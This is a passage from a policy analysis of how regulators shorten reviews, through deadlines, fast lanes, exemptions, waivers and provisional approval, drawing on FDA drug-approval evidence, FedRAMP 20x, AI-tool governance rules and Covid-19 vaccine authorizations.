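Amsterdam's welfare model fits Gans's description, because its decisive faults appeared only in the live pilot. DES fits neither model. Its harm took 15 to 20 years to appear, so giving the drug to more women sooner would have created more victims long before there was any warning. Faster adoption is a good way to learn about harms only when they appear quickly.

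The amount of evidence needed also depends on how rare the harm is. If a fault hurts one patient in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. A hospital that handles 300 cases a month would take ten months to reach that number, and ten such hospitals sharing their results would take one. A hospital with 3,000 past cases on file with known outcomes could run the tool on them in a few days, before any patient is exposed, though this would find only the faults that past cases can reveal.

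## Shortening a review: deadlines, fast lanes, exemptions and waivers

When further checking is no longer worth the wait, an institution can set a deadline, move some products ahead in the queue, reuse existing evidence, drop some requirements, or postpone the rules. All of these save time, but some reduce the checking without shortening the queue.

### Deadlines

Under the 1992 user-fee law, the time limit for a review runs from the date a company submits its application. The limit was six months for priority drugs, meaning those that have no satisfactory alternative or clearly improve on existing treatment, and twelve months for standard drugs, which fell to ten after 1997. Because the fees depended on meeting these limits, FDA staff had a strong reason to finish just in time and much less reason to hurry the review of a drug that had already missed its deadline.

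Carpenter and colleagues first tested whether the deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. After the law, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in its eighth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either of the others. Approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth once it was ten. It is hard to explain that two-month shift by anything other than the change in deadline.

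The first version of Carpenter's study of what happened to the drugs after approval, published in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, covered 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 97 of them won approval within two months of the deadline. Of those, 14 (14 percent) later left the market for safety reasons or needed a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Only seven of the other 216 (3 percent) did, so the odds were about five times as high for drugs approved near the deadline.

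The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The table gives its odds ratios for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, compared with drugs approved at any other time. The ranges were calculated from the published standard errors.

| What happened later | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
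| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| A dosage form taken off sale | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also drew about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The estimates have wide ranges because few drugs leave the market, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

The FDA rejected the 2008 result, saying that its own record of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and officials including the economist Clark Nardinelli disputed the study in print. With only 21 problem drugs, correcting a few approval dates can change the answer. If four of the 14 had really been approved outside the two-month window, there would be 10 problem drugs among the 93 approved inside it and 11 among the 220 approved outside it, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance.

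In a 2008 study of the same law, Grabowski and Richard Wang found no sign that faster reviews had led to more serious side effects. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had about 1.9 times as many later safety events, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many. These results are compatible if the harm comes from rushing the end of a review rather than from a short review itself.

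Harder drugs may also take longer to review, so that the easy ones finish early and the worrying ones run up against the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that were similar in every respect they could measure, and the gap remained, but they could not measure reviewers' private doubts. Carpenter said of the 2008 study that nobody could point to a single drug and show that two more months would have made the difference.

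If the deadline caused the whole gap in the 2008 figures, the 97 drugs would have had about three serious safety problems at the lower rate, instead of 14. The bunching therefore accounts for at most about 11 problem drugs in twelve years, which has to be weighed against the months saved on all 313.

The most likely explanation is that staff cut the work that comes last. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried most about the end of the review, when they consult outside advisers and settle the label. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. If so, the deadline also left less time to settle the label, which gives doctors instructions for using the drug safely.

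An office can also meet a deadline by refusing an application. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal just before the limit passes the work back to the company, at little risk to the FDA's reputation. An office that reviews AI tools could meet a 30-day target by returning forms as incomplete on day 29. Anyone with the dates can look for both problems by plotting decisions and returned applications by day of review, and checking whether tools approved in the last few days before the deadline needed more fixes afterwards.

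A deadline doesn't add reviewers. In the review office described earlier, which receives 9.5 cases a month and can finish ten, about 60 percent of cases would miss a one-month limit unless staff did less work on each. Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA commissioner in 2008, complained that Congress had given his agency 180 days to answer certain petitions about generic drugs but no money to do it, so staff would have to take time from other duties. Carpenter recommended relying less on deadlines and hiring many more staff.

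Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the deadlines were "guidelines" and that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official said managers were allowed to miss a deadline if they needed to. A deadline that staff can miss for a stated reason probably does less harm than an absolute one. It may be better still to set a deadline only for the first answer, since that would shorten the wait before anyone opens the file without rushing the last weeks of the review.

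### Fast lanes

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a target of one to two months for decisions on selected drugs, compared with about six months on the fastest existing route. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for a voucher: a public health crisis, an innovative treatment, a large unmet medical need, manufacturing in the United States, and affordability. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

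Part of the saving depends on when the clock starts. Under the targets the FDA gives companies, the review of one or two months begins only after about 60 days of exchanges before the application and a shortened check that the application is complete. If that check takes two weeks, the whole process takes roughly three and a half to four and a half months. Some of the saving is real, because staff can read finished parts of the application while the company prepares the rest, which cuts waiting time without reducing the evidence.

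The FDA awarded the first nine vouchers in October 2025. By November 2026 it had awarded 22 and approved 12 of the drugs. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several of them reached approval at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. They include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly. Getting these drugs eight months sooner is a large benefit for patients who needed them.

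The safety of those approvals is still unknown, and 12 drugs may be too few ever to establish it. If voucher drugs had serious problems at the 14 percent rate of Carpenter's deadline drugs, there would be a 15 percent chance of seeing none among the 12. At the 3 percent rate, the chance would be about 67 percent. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that the lane is safe. The early drugs were also not typical. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reports that reviewers chose some of the first ones because they could vet them quickly.

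The FDA missed many of its own targets. In January 2026 Reuters reported that at least seven voucher drugs were under review and that the reviews of four were running late by weeks or more. Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield had a decision date of 21 November, but reviewers held it up over reports of side effects, including a death. They also delayed bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, over doubts about the trial data and a possible risk of abuse.

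Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the delays "a very good sign" because they showed that the agency was still willing to stop and check. Her view is reasonable, since staff who approved every drug on the target date would repeat the pattern Carpenter found. The FDA refused bitopertin in February. In May, Sanofi asked to take Tzield out of the programme after reports that a senior official had interfered with the review, according to BioSpace.

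Reviewers mostly complained about what they had to leave out. For more than 30 years, FDA staff have taken 60 days to check that an application contains everything it should. Lilly wanted one week for its pill and settled for two. One person involved told Perrone that key chemistry data still seemed to be missing, and that a senior official said staff could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Anxious staff may describe a disagreement in the worst light, and the health department said reviewers could adjust timelines as needed. But the check for missing data is a poor place to save time, because it takes little effort and catches gaps that later work can't make up for.

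Who decides is also disputed. The FDA says the usual drug centre decides after a discussion with a council of senior officials. Perrone's sources said the council voted and staff reviewers had no vote. Two senior officials, George Tidmarsh and Sara Brenner, declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted it was legal.

Former FDA leaders objected to the target itself. *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, quotes Peter Stein, former head of the office of new drugs, calling the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug centre, told a meeting covered by Bloomberg Law that a 50-patient study of a terminal disease should not take as long to review as a 5,000-patient study of a mild one. His argument supports varying review times between drugs rather than setting one fast target for all the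 favoured ones.

Woodcock said at the same meeting that the vouchers penalised the review staff and probably every other application. Queue arithmetic supports her if staff numbers are fixed. An application that jumps ahead of 80 others is reviewed sooner by the length of 80 reviews, and each of the 80 is delayed by the length of one. If all reviews take equally long, the total waiting time doesn't change. Jumping the queue does good only when the favoured drug is worth more per month than the ones it passes.

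That makes the choice of drugs the most important part of a fast lane, and the voucher criteria were loose. Companies applied with a 350-word statement. Affordability and domestic manufacturing may be good aims, but neither measures how much patients lose by waiting. Al-Faruque (2025), in *This Week*, describes staff concerns that political appointees had steered vouchers to companies that agreed to the administration's drug-price deals. According to Perrone, a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year, so there was little spare capacity for the extra work.

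The programme may now be over. Makary left in May 2026, and Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved it. One source said leaders were keeping applications open but not advancing them. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is continuing while officials study comments from a public hearing in June. McGovern reports that career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

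One of the last approvals suggests that not all of the speed came from the voucher. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, for advanced pancreatic cancer, without putting it before the council and on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs. The agency already had older fast routes set in law by Congress. A fair estimate of what the voucher achieved should compare each drug with the quickest of those routes, because the standard ten-month review is the wrong baseline for a drug like this one.

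### Reusing evidence: FedRAMP 20x

Avoiding repeated work can also shorten a review, which is the purpose of FedRAMP's shared security assessments. The old process depended on long written descriptions of a company's security controls. The newer FedRAMP 20x relies more on measured results, called key security indicators, which software can check automatically. That cuts the time spent writing documents, reading them and waiting in between.

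In August 2025 GSA, which runs FedRAMP, said the approach would cut authorization "from months to a few weeks". It put AI assistants for federal workers first, if their makers could meet the pilot requirements within two months of qualifying. GSA also warned that this would slow FedRAMP's other projects, a drawback that announcements of fast lanes usually omit.

The pilots initially authorized about half of the submissions they received. According to the FedRAMP record, the first phase authorized 12 of 26 at the low security level and the second authorized 8 of 14 at the moderate level, with more authorizations to follow in both phases. A government shutdown delayed the start of the second phase to November 2025. The automated process was therefore selective, although the totals don't show whether the other submissions had weak security or were incomplete.

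FedRAMP then kept to its timetable for opening the process to everyone. It had promised final rules by the end of June 2026 and a working pipeline by September. *Propelling Change* (2026), which FedRAMP published on 25 June, announced the rules and gave opening dates in August. The table shows how far each class had progressed by 3 November, when Will reported the first full certification at the moderate level.

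| Class | Nearest older level | Open to applicants | Certified by 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | 3 August 2026 | 7 |
| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | None in full, 12 from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | 1 in full, 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Not yet | None |

The AI search company Perplexity received the Class C certification about two months after applications opened, and it may have prepared for months beforehand. So "a few weeks" was optimistic, at least for the first company through. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. The first Class A certification under 20x came more than 17 months after the program was announced.

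FedRAMP planned to begin a pilot of Class D, for the most sensitive systems, in the last quarter of 2026, open to companies that had earned a full Class C certification by 1 December. *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), by Lazarus Alliance, a firm that sells compliance services, reports that FedRAMP has moved the pilot to January 2027. The delay matters most to agencies with highly sensitive data, but a slower start is also easiest to defend there because a security failure would do the most damage.

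None of these figures measure security. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show it. To find out what the automated checks miss, FedRAMP could have human assessors carry out the old type of review on a few randomly chosen certified products. If the assessors keep finding serious weaknesses that the checks missed, the new process is saving time by leaving out evidence that the old reviews would have collected.

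A certificate doesn't replace the agency's own ATO or impact assessment, so an agency that waited for the certificate before starting them would save less time than the shorter certification suggests.

### Exempting tools from review

In an August 2026 memo, OPM treated most hiring tools as probably not high-impact, which steers agencies toward skipping review. Tools outside the high-impact category are exempt from review before use, and also from monitoring and the other duties that apply during use.

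Exempting tools from the review wait has a very different effect from exempting them from monitoring. Suppose a hospital considers a group of tools low-risk, each with a 1 percent chance of being harmful instead of the 5 percent in the original example. The other figures stay the same, and a review takes a month. The hospital needs six months to notice a harmful tool with monitoring and 24 months without it.

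| What the hospital does | Expected harm per tool | Benefit lost to waiting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the tool, then monitors it | $12,000 | $39,600 | $51,600 |
| Skips the review but monitors the tool | $30,000 | none | $30,000 |
| Skips both | $120,000 | none | $120,000 |

Skipping the review saves $21,600 per tool, but skipping the monitoring as well results in a net loss of $68,400 per tool. An exemption that reclassifies a tool, such as a ruling that it is not high-impact, usually removes both the review and the monitoring.

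Hiring software is a hard case because its harm could stay hidden for years unless the agency compares results across groups of applicants. Someone whom a program wrongly marks down usually gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and may never learn that software was involved. OPM may be right that software which only helps a person decide needs no long review in advance, but the agency should still keep checking it.

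Some exempted tools will also turn out to be riskier than staff thought. In the same example, with monitoring in place, wrongly exempting a tool that has a 5 percent chance of harm loses $52,000. Exemptions are still worthwhile on average if staff misjudge no more than about 29 percent of the tools they exempt. An agency can check its error rate by taking a random sample of its exempt tools each year and having someone from another office classify them without seeing the first answer.

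If the high-impact category keeps shrinking while the tools stay the same, agencies may be abusing the label. A single reclassification isn't enough to tell.

### Waiving a requirement for one tool

A waiver is narrower than an exemption, because the tool stays in the high-impact category and one official excuses it from a particular safeguard. Under OMB's 2025 memorandum, the chief AI officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that tool in its setting, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must track its waivers, review them if circumstances change and report them to OMB.

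The first ground resembles the calculation in the hospital example but counts only harm. A hospital could justify a waiver by showing that patients would suffer more from three months without a diagnostic tool than from using it before the full test. Convenience alone would not justify one. Delaying an office assistant that saved every employee half an hour a day could cost a lot of money, but the assistant would still not qualify unless its absence stopped critical work. The waiver rule therefore gives less weight to lost benefits than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, which seems reasonable where the people at risk are not the people who save the time.

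The second ground is looser because "critical" work covers a great deal in some departments, and the department that wants the tool also describes how critical the work is. A useful waiver specifies the missing safeguard, what staff will do in its place, and a fixed end date. If the same waiver keeps coming up for renewal, either the requirement doesn't suit that kind of tool and OMB should change it, or nobody is trying to meet it.

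A Department of Homeland Security rule of October 2026 goes further and lets one official waive any requirement. Carroll's account of security approvals supports this by showing how files stall when no single person has both the authority and a reason to decide, and in an emergency even a week's delay can be dangerous. But whether such a broad power is used well depends on the reasons its holder has to write down. The voucher programme shows the risk, because the dispute over who could sign came after the promises to companies. An independent office that reviewed each waiver within a few weeks would keep most of the speed and could reverse bad waivers before a tool had spread.

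### Postponing the rules

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on high-risk AI, which includes software for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers have to manage risks, test the system, document it and arrange human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

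Standards that aren't ready yet are a serious reason to shorten or waive a review, because reviewers who don't know what to look for take just as long and catch less. In the original hospital example, if a one-month review catches fewer than about 25 percent of harmful tools, the benefit lost to the delay exceeds the harm prevented. If better tests are a year away, it can be sensible to wait for them and let people use the tools in the meantime.

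But a postponement applies to every tool in the category, including the ones that existing tests would have caught. Its effects can also last after it ends. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. Delaying the starting date by 16 months would also delay the cut-off for older systems. A hiring program first sold during those months could stay outside the rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly, so companies would have a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible.

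Some American agencies missed OMB's April 2026 deadline even though they had only one or two high-impact tools to document, which suggests that extra time helps only if someone uses it. European legislators could have paired a later date with intermediate steps, such as a public register of high-risk systems already in use and a duty to report serious failures. Neither step depends on finished technical standards, and both would produce evidence before the main rules take effect.

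## Provisional approval of medicines and its record

A regulator can also shorten the wait by approving a drug before the evidence is complete, on condition that the company finishes gathering it while selling the drug. The FDA has done this since 1992 and had granted 344 such approvals by the end of 2024. That is enough approvals to see how often the early evidence held up, and how long patients kept taking the drugs when it didn't.

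### How accelerated approval works

A trial of a drug for an aggressive cancer may take years to show whether patients live longer, but doctors can see within months whether tumours shrink. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA can approve a drug if its effect on a surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company then normally has to run a confirmatory trial, which measures the benefit itself. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval. If it fails, the company or the FDA withdraws approval for that use, though the drug may stay on sale for other diseases.

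The scheme, called accelerated approval, began as a response to AIDS, when patients were dying faster than ordinary trials could finish. It worked well at first. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, there were 52 approvals in the first ten years, of which 65 percent were for infectious diseases and 44 became full approvals. Since 2012, more than four in five accelerated approvals have been for cancer.

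Tumours can shrink without patients living longer, and surrogate measures such as tumour size don't capture side effects. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to slow the disease. Later trials found no gain in survival, partly because the treatment itself killed some patients.

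Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, which could end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that might not give them the drug. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found four confirmatory studies that had not started after more than ten years. Gregg Gonsalves, who campaigned for faster approval of AIDS drugs in the 1980s, told NPR that the bargain was broken.

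Congress gave the FDA more power in late 2022, after the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against its advisers' recommendation and three advisers resigned. The table shows what each party must now do.

| Step | Who acts | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Set the terms of the confirmatory trial, such as its completion date | FDA | The day of approval at the latest |
| Start the trial | Company | Before approval or by a later date, if the FDA requires it |
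| Report progress, which the FDA must publish | Company | Every 180 days |
| Finish the trial | Company | The target date in the FDA's terms |
| Withdraw approval if the trial fails or stalls | FDA | No time limit |

The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, if the trial fails, if other evidence undermines the drug, or if the company promotes it misleadingly. Before withdrawing a drug, the agency must explain its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and answer public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks for one and none has already advised on the withdrawal. The law allows withdrawal in these cases but does not require it, so a company can miss its trial deadline and keep selling the drug.

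The European Union's version is the conditional marketing authorization. The European Commission grants it, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), to drugs that address an unmet medical need and whose benefits appear to outweigh their risks. The company must be likely to supply the missing data, and having the drug immediately must be worth the risk of knowing less about it. The company must apply each year to renew the authorization, which otherwise lapses, whereas an American one continues by default. The EMA can still recommend renewal when a study is late, so the yearly expiry does not guarantee prompt evidence.

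European regulators also often decide without survival data. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* looked at 52 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval in the United States and that both the EMA and England's health-technology assessor had reviewed. For 43 of them, nobody had yet shown a survival benefit. Regulators can also interpret the same trial differently. BioWorld reported that in December 2022 the FDA asked Oncopeptides to withdraw its myeloma drug Pepaxto because of a confirmatory trial. The following September, the EMA's committee used data from that trial to support giving the drug earlier in treatment.

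### How many drugs kept their approval

A 2024 JAMA study by Ian Liu and colleagues covered 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) and HealthDay's *AACR* reported its results. Larger counts have since appeared. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer uses, and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the scheme, covers every disease.

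| Approvals counted | Full approval | Withdrawn | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| 167 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 90 for cancer, 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Of the 110 pending approvals in the first row, 87 were less than five years old. Among approvals with a final decision, the FDA or the company withdrew about one in five.

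Full approval does not always mean that a drug helps people live longer or better. In the JAMA study, 63 percent of the cancer uses won full approval, but confirmatory trials showed longer life or better quality of life for only 43 percent. Naci and colleagues found proof of longer survival for 25 of the 51 uses with full approval. Trials showed no survival benefit for 15 others, and the effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 11. The FDA often granted full approval based on a second surrogate result. Some of these drugs may still help. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows, which shrinks the difference in survival even if the drug works.

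Whether provisional approval did more good than harm depends heavily on how success is defined. In *Predictors of withdrawal*, 77 percent of the cancer uses with a final decision received full approval, after a median of 3.1 years, and 23 percent failed, after a median of 3.8. If full approval counts as success and every drug has the same number of patients, early access did more good than harm unless a year on a failed drug did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a year on a working drug did good.

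If only proven longer survival counts as success, 27 of the 57 uses with a known answer succeeded in the data from Naci and colleagues. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that drugs with a survival benefit reached full approval in a median of 2.15 years, while those without one took 3.70 years. On these figures, early access was worthwhile only if a year on a failed drug did less than about half as much harm as a year on a successful drug did good. Harm here includes side effects, financial costs and the loss of any better treatment that the patient gave up.

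Decisions seem to be getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer uses fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 in 2014–2024, and the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Part of this is an artefact, because a count ending in 2024 includes a drug provisionally approved in 2020 only if its case was decided within four years, and slower cases are still pending. But the FDA has clearly become more willing to withdraw approval, since 25 cancer uses have lost it since 2021, compared with six from 1999 to 2021.

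### What early access gained

Naci and colleagues also estimated the benefit that patients would have lost if the FDA had waited for the confirmatory trials. For each of the 90 cancer uses, they estimated how many people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, received the drug between its early approval and the final decision, then applied the survival difference from the trials. By their estimate, the 178,708 patients gained about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months each.

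Very few of them gained five months. Three approvals produced 68 percent of the total, and 41 of the 90 produced no gain.

Melanoma is the clearest success. In 2014 the FDA gave early approval to pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, for advanced melanoma, and full approval followed in 2015. The drug's maker, Merck, says accelerated approval made it available about three years sooner than the ordinary route would have. Longer follow-up has since shown much better ten-year survival than with earlier treatments. Melanoma patients in the Medicare study gained about 1.6 years of life each, mostly from the similar drug nivolumab, at an extra cost to Medicare of about $26,000 per year gained. The estimated gain may be too high, because Naci and colleagues assigned all unclear nivolumab use to the melanoma treatment with the largest benefit.

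In breast cancer, 31,245 patients gained an average of about 19 days of life each, at a cost of $4.5 million per year of life gained. Three of the six breast cancer approvals were for drugs that lengthened survival, but the FDA reached a decision on those in an average of 16 months, compared with 36 months for the other three. Most patients with early access therefore took drugs that did not lengthen their lives.

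Over all 90 uses, early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. But much of that money went to drug companies as profit. Philipson and colleagues counted company profits as a gain when they valued the user-fee law, and by that method early access would look considerably better. By either method, deciding sooner on the drugs that failed would have saved much of the cost without giving up the gains from treating melanoma.

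### Two failures, from approval to removal

The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, based on how often tumours shrank and for how long. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca, to a lower dose combined with another drug, or to standard chemotherapy (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). On 12 June 2026 the maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced that patients on Zepzelca alone had lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on chemotherapy. Jazz agreed to drop this use, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September.

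Doctors could therefore prescribe Zepzelca for this use for six years and three months. It took six of those years to find out that the drug did not lengthen lives, and less than four months to withdraw the approval. The full results have not appeared in a journal, so it is unclear whether Zepzelca shortened lives or only failed to lengthen them. Serious side effects occurred in 35 percent of patients on Zepzelca and 64 percent of those on chemotherapy, so some patients may have been more comfortable even if they did not live longer.

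Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long withdrawal can take when the company resists. The FDA approved it in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and that year the FDA's advisers voted nine to seven to withdraw the drug. The FDA then proposed withdrawal, which the maker contested. A second panel voted 14 to one for withdrawal in October 2022, and the drug left the market in 2023, 30 months after the proposal. Women had used it for about eight years before the trial failed and continued to use it for about four years afterward.

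Makena was an exception. According to *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* (2026), companies requested 92 percent of withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three contested cases. The Avastin case took 11 months. The Pepaxto case, under the 2022 powers, took seven months from the FDA's formal proposal, but about 14 months from the agency's first request to the company.

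Doctors often respond to a failed trial before the regulator does. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research in which use of cancer drugs with accelerated approval fell after a negative trial, although the drugs remained on sale for other cancers. Publishing failed trials promptly may therefore prevent much of the harm that a slow withdrawal would cause.

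### Covid-19 vaccines

The emergency authorization of the Covid-19 vaccines is a strong case that delay can do more harm than it prevents. Moderna finalized the genetic sequence of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, and the first volunteers received it on 16 March. That month the government's leading infectious-disease official told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Both received emergency use authorizations, which the FDA can grant to unapproved products during a declared emergency if the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

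Mulligan, an economist who had worked in the Trump White House before the pandemic, estimated what a further six months would have cost the United States. His simpler method counts only deaths:

1. Without a vaccine, about 250,000 Americans would die in six months.
2. The vaccine would prevent 90 percent of those deaths.
3. Each death costs $2.1 million. Mulligan starts from $9.8 million for an average American and scales it down because the people who died of Covid-19 had about four years of healthy life left, compared with 19 for the general population.
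4. Multiplying these gives $470 billion.

His other method adds the cost of avoiding infection, for example by closing businesses and schools. Mulligan estimates that shutting all non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and cut private output by about 25 percent. He assumes a vaccine would restore between 3 and 10 percent of output and prevent between a third and two-thirds of deaths. Under these assumptions, the six-month delay costs between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion.

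The range is wide because Mulligan assumes the effect on output rather than measuring it. The simpler estimate also treats everyone as vaccinated. If vaccinated people accounted for only two-thirds of the deaths at stake, that estimate would fall to about $315 billion, still a very large loss for half a year. Mulligan values an older person's death at far less than the usual American figure, which lowers his estimate.

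Mulligan also points out that people waiting for approval turn to substitutes that no regulator has tested, much as office workers do with unapproved chatbots. While waiting for the vaccine, many school districts made reopening conditional on vaccinating teachers, and a fifth of adults skipped or delayed medical care for serious problems. A review that counts only the vaccine's own risks leaves out the harm from those substitutes.

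Even the low figure is about $2.6 billion a day. Pfizer applied on 20 November, and at that rate the FDA's three-week review would have cost $54 billion, equivalent to about 26,000 deaths. That overstates the cost of a short review, because the government had paid companies to manufacture doses before authorization, as part of a $20 billion programme, and production continued during the review. The delay held back the scarce first doses but did not push the whole vaccination campaign back by three weeks.

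Much of what made the COVID-19 vaccines fast in 2020 would be hard to repeat for an ordinary drug. The trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and measured the disease itself, so the FDA did not have to rely on a surrogate endpoint. Infection was so common that the trials had an answer within months. The FDA also required a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, and kept that requirement despite pressure. The time saved came mostly from running trials, manufacturing and review side by side, which removes the waiting between stages and loses little evidence. This is expensive because somebody has to pay for doses that may turn out to be useless, and few diseases do enough harm per month to justify it.

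The same emergency power worked badly without large trials. In March 2020 the FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19, and in June it revoked the authorization because the drug was unlikely to work. Close monitoring after authorization can catch harms too rare for any trial of practical size to detect. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million doses.

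### Making the bargain hold

Confirmatory evidence comes sooner if the trial is running before approval. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the trial had already begun, and 4.9 years if it started afterwards. Companies with strong drugs may also start their trials earlier, so requiring an early start would by itself probably save less than 1.9 years.

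Recruiting patients for a study after a drug is approved can go very badly. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases and required a further safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that only 21 had joined by late 2025. In the meantime, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was meant to examine.

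Requiring confirmatory trials to start before early approval also delays access to useful drugs. Suppose the requirement delays every early approval by six months but produces each trial's result 1.9 years sooner. With the success and failure rates given earlier, it is worthwhile if a year on a failed drug does more than about 0.9 times as much harm as a year on a successful drug does good, counting full approval as success. If only longer survival counts as success, the threshold falls to about 0.2. The rule is hardest to apply to very rare diseases. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart. The small company that developed the first drug for it planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let enrolment start in 2026.

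If provisional approvals expired on a fixed date, the company would bear the burden of a late trial. Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, shows why that may be necessary. FDA staff thought a treatment should raise a missing muscle protein to at least 10 percent of its normal level. The agency approved the drug in 2016 although treated patients had less than 1 percent. The company has since missed its deadline for confirmatory evidence but still sells the drug.

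Confirmatory trials are often late. In a study described by RAPS, 54 percent of 177 confirmatory trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021 missed their due date. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 requirements overdue in January 2026, most by only a few months. A strict expiry would have removed all 24 approvals, including one for a lung cancer drug that about 35,000 Americans could be eligible for. With a one-year grace period, only seven would have lapsed. Regulators could also let existing patients continue treatment while barring new ones, which would protect people who are doing well and keep pressure on the company.

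The FDA should be able to withdraw a drug without the company's consent, and since 2022 it has had a workable way to do so. A company's written appeal goes to the FDA commissioner or to a delegate who took no part in the proposal to withdraw the drug, apart from meeting the company about it. Medicare can also refuse to pay for a drug unless doctors collect evidence on the patients who take it, as it did with Aduhelm and similar Alzheimer's drugs.

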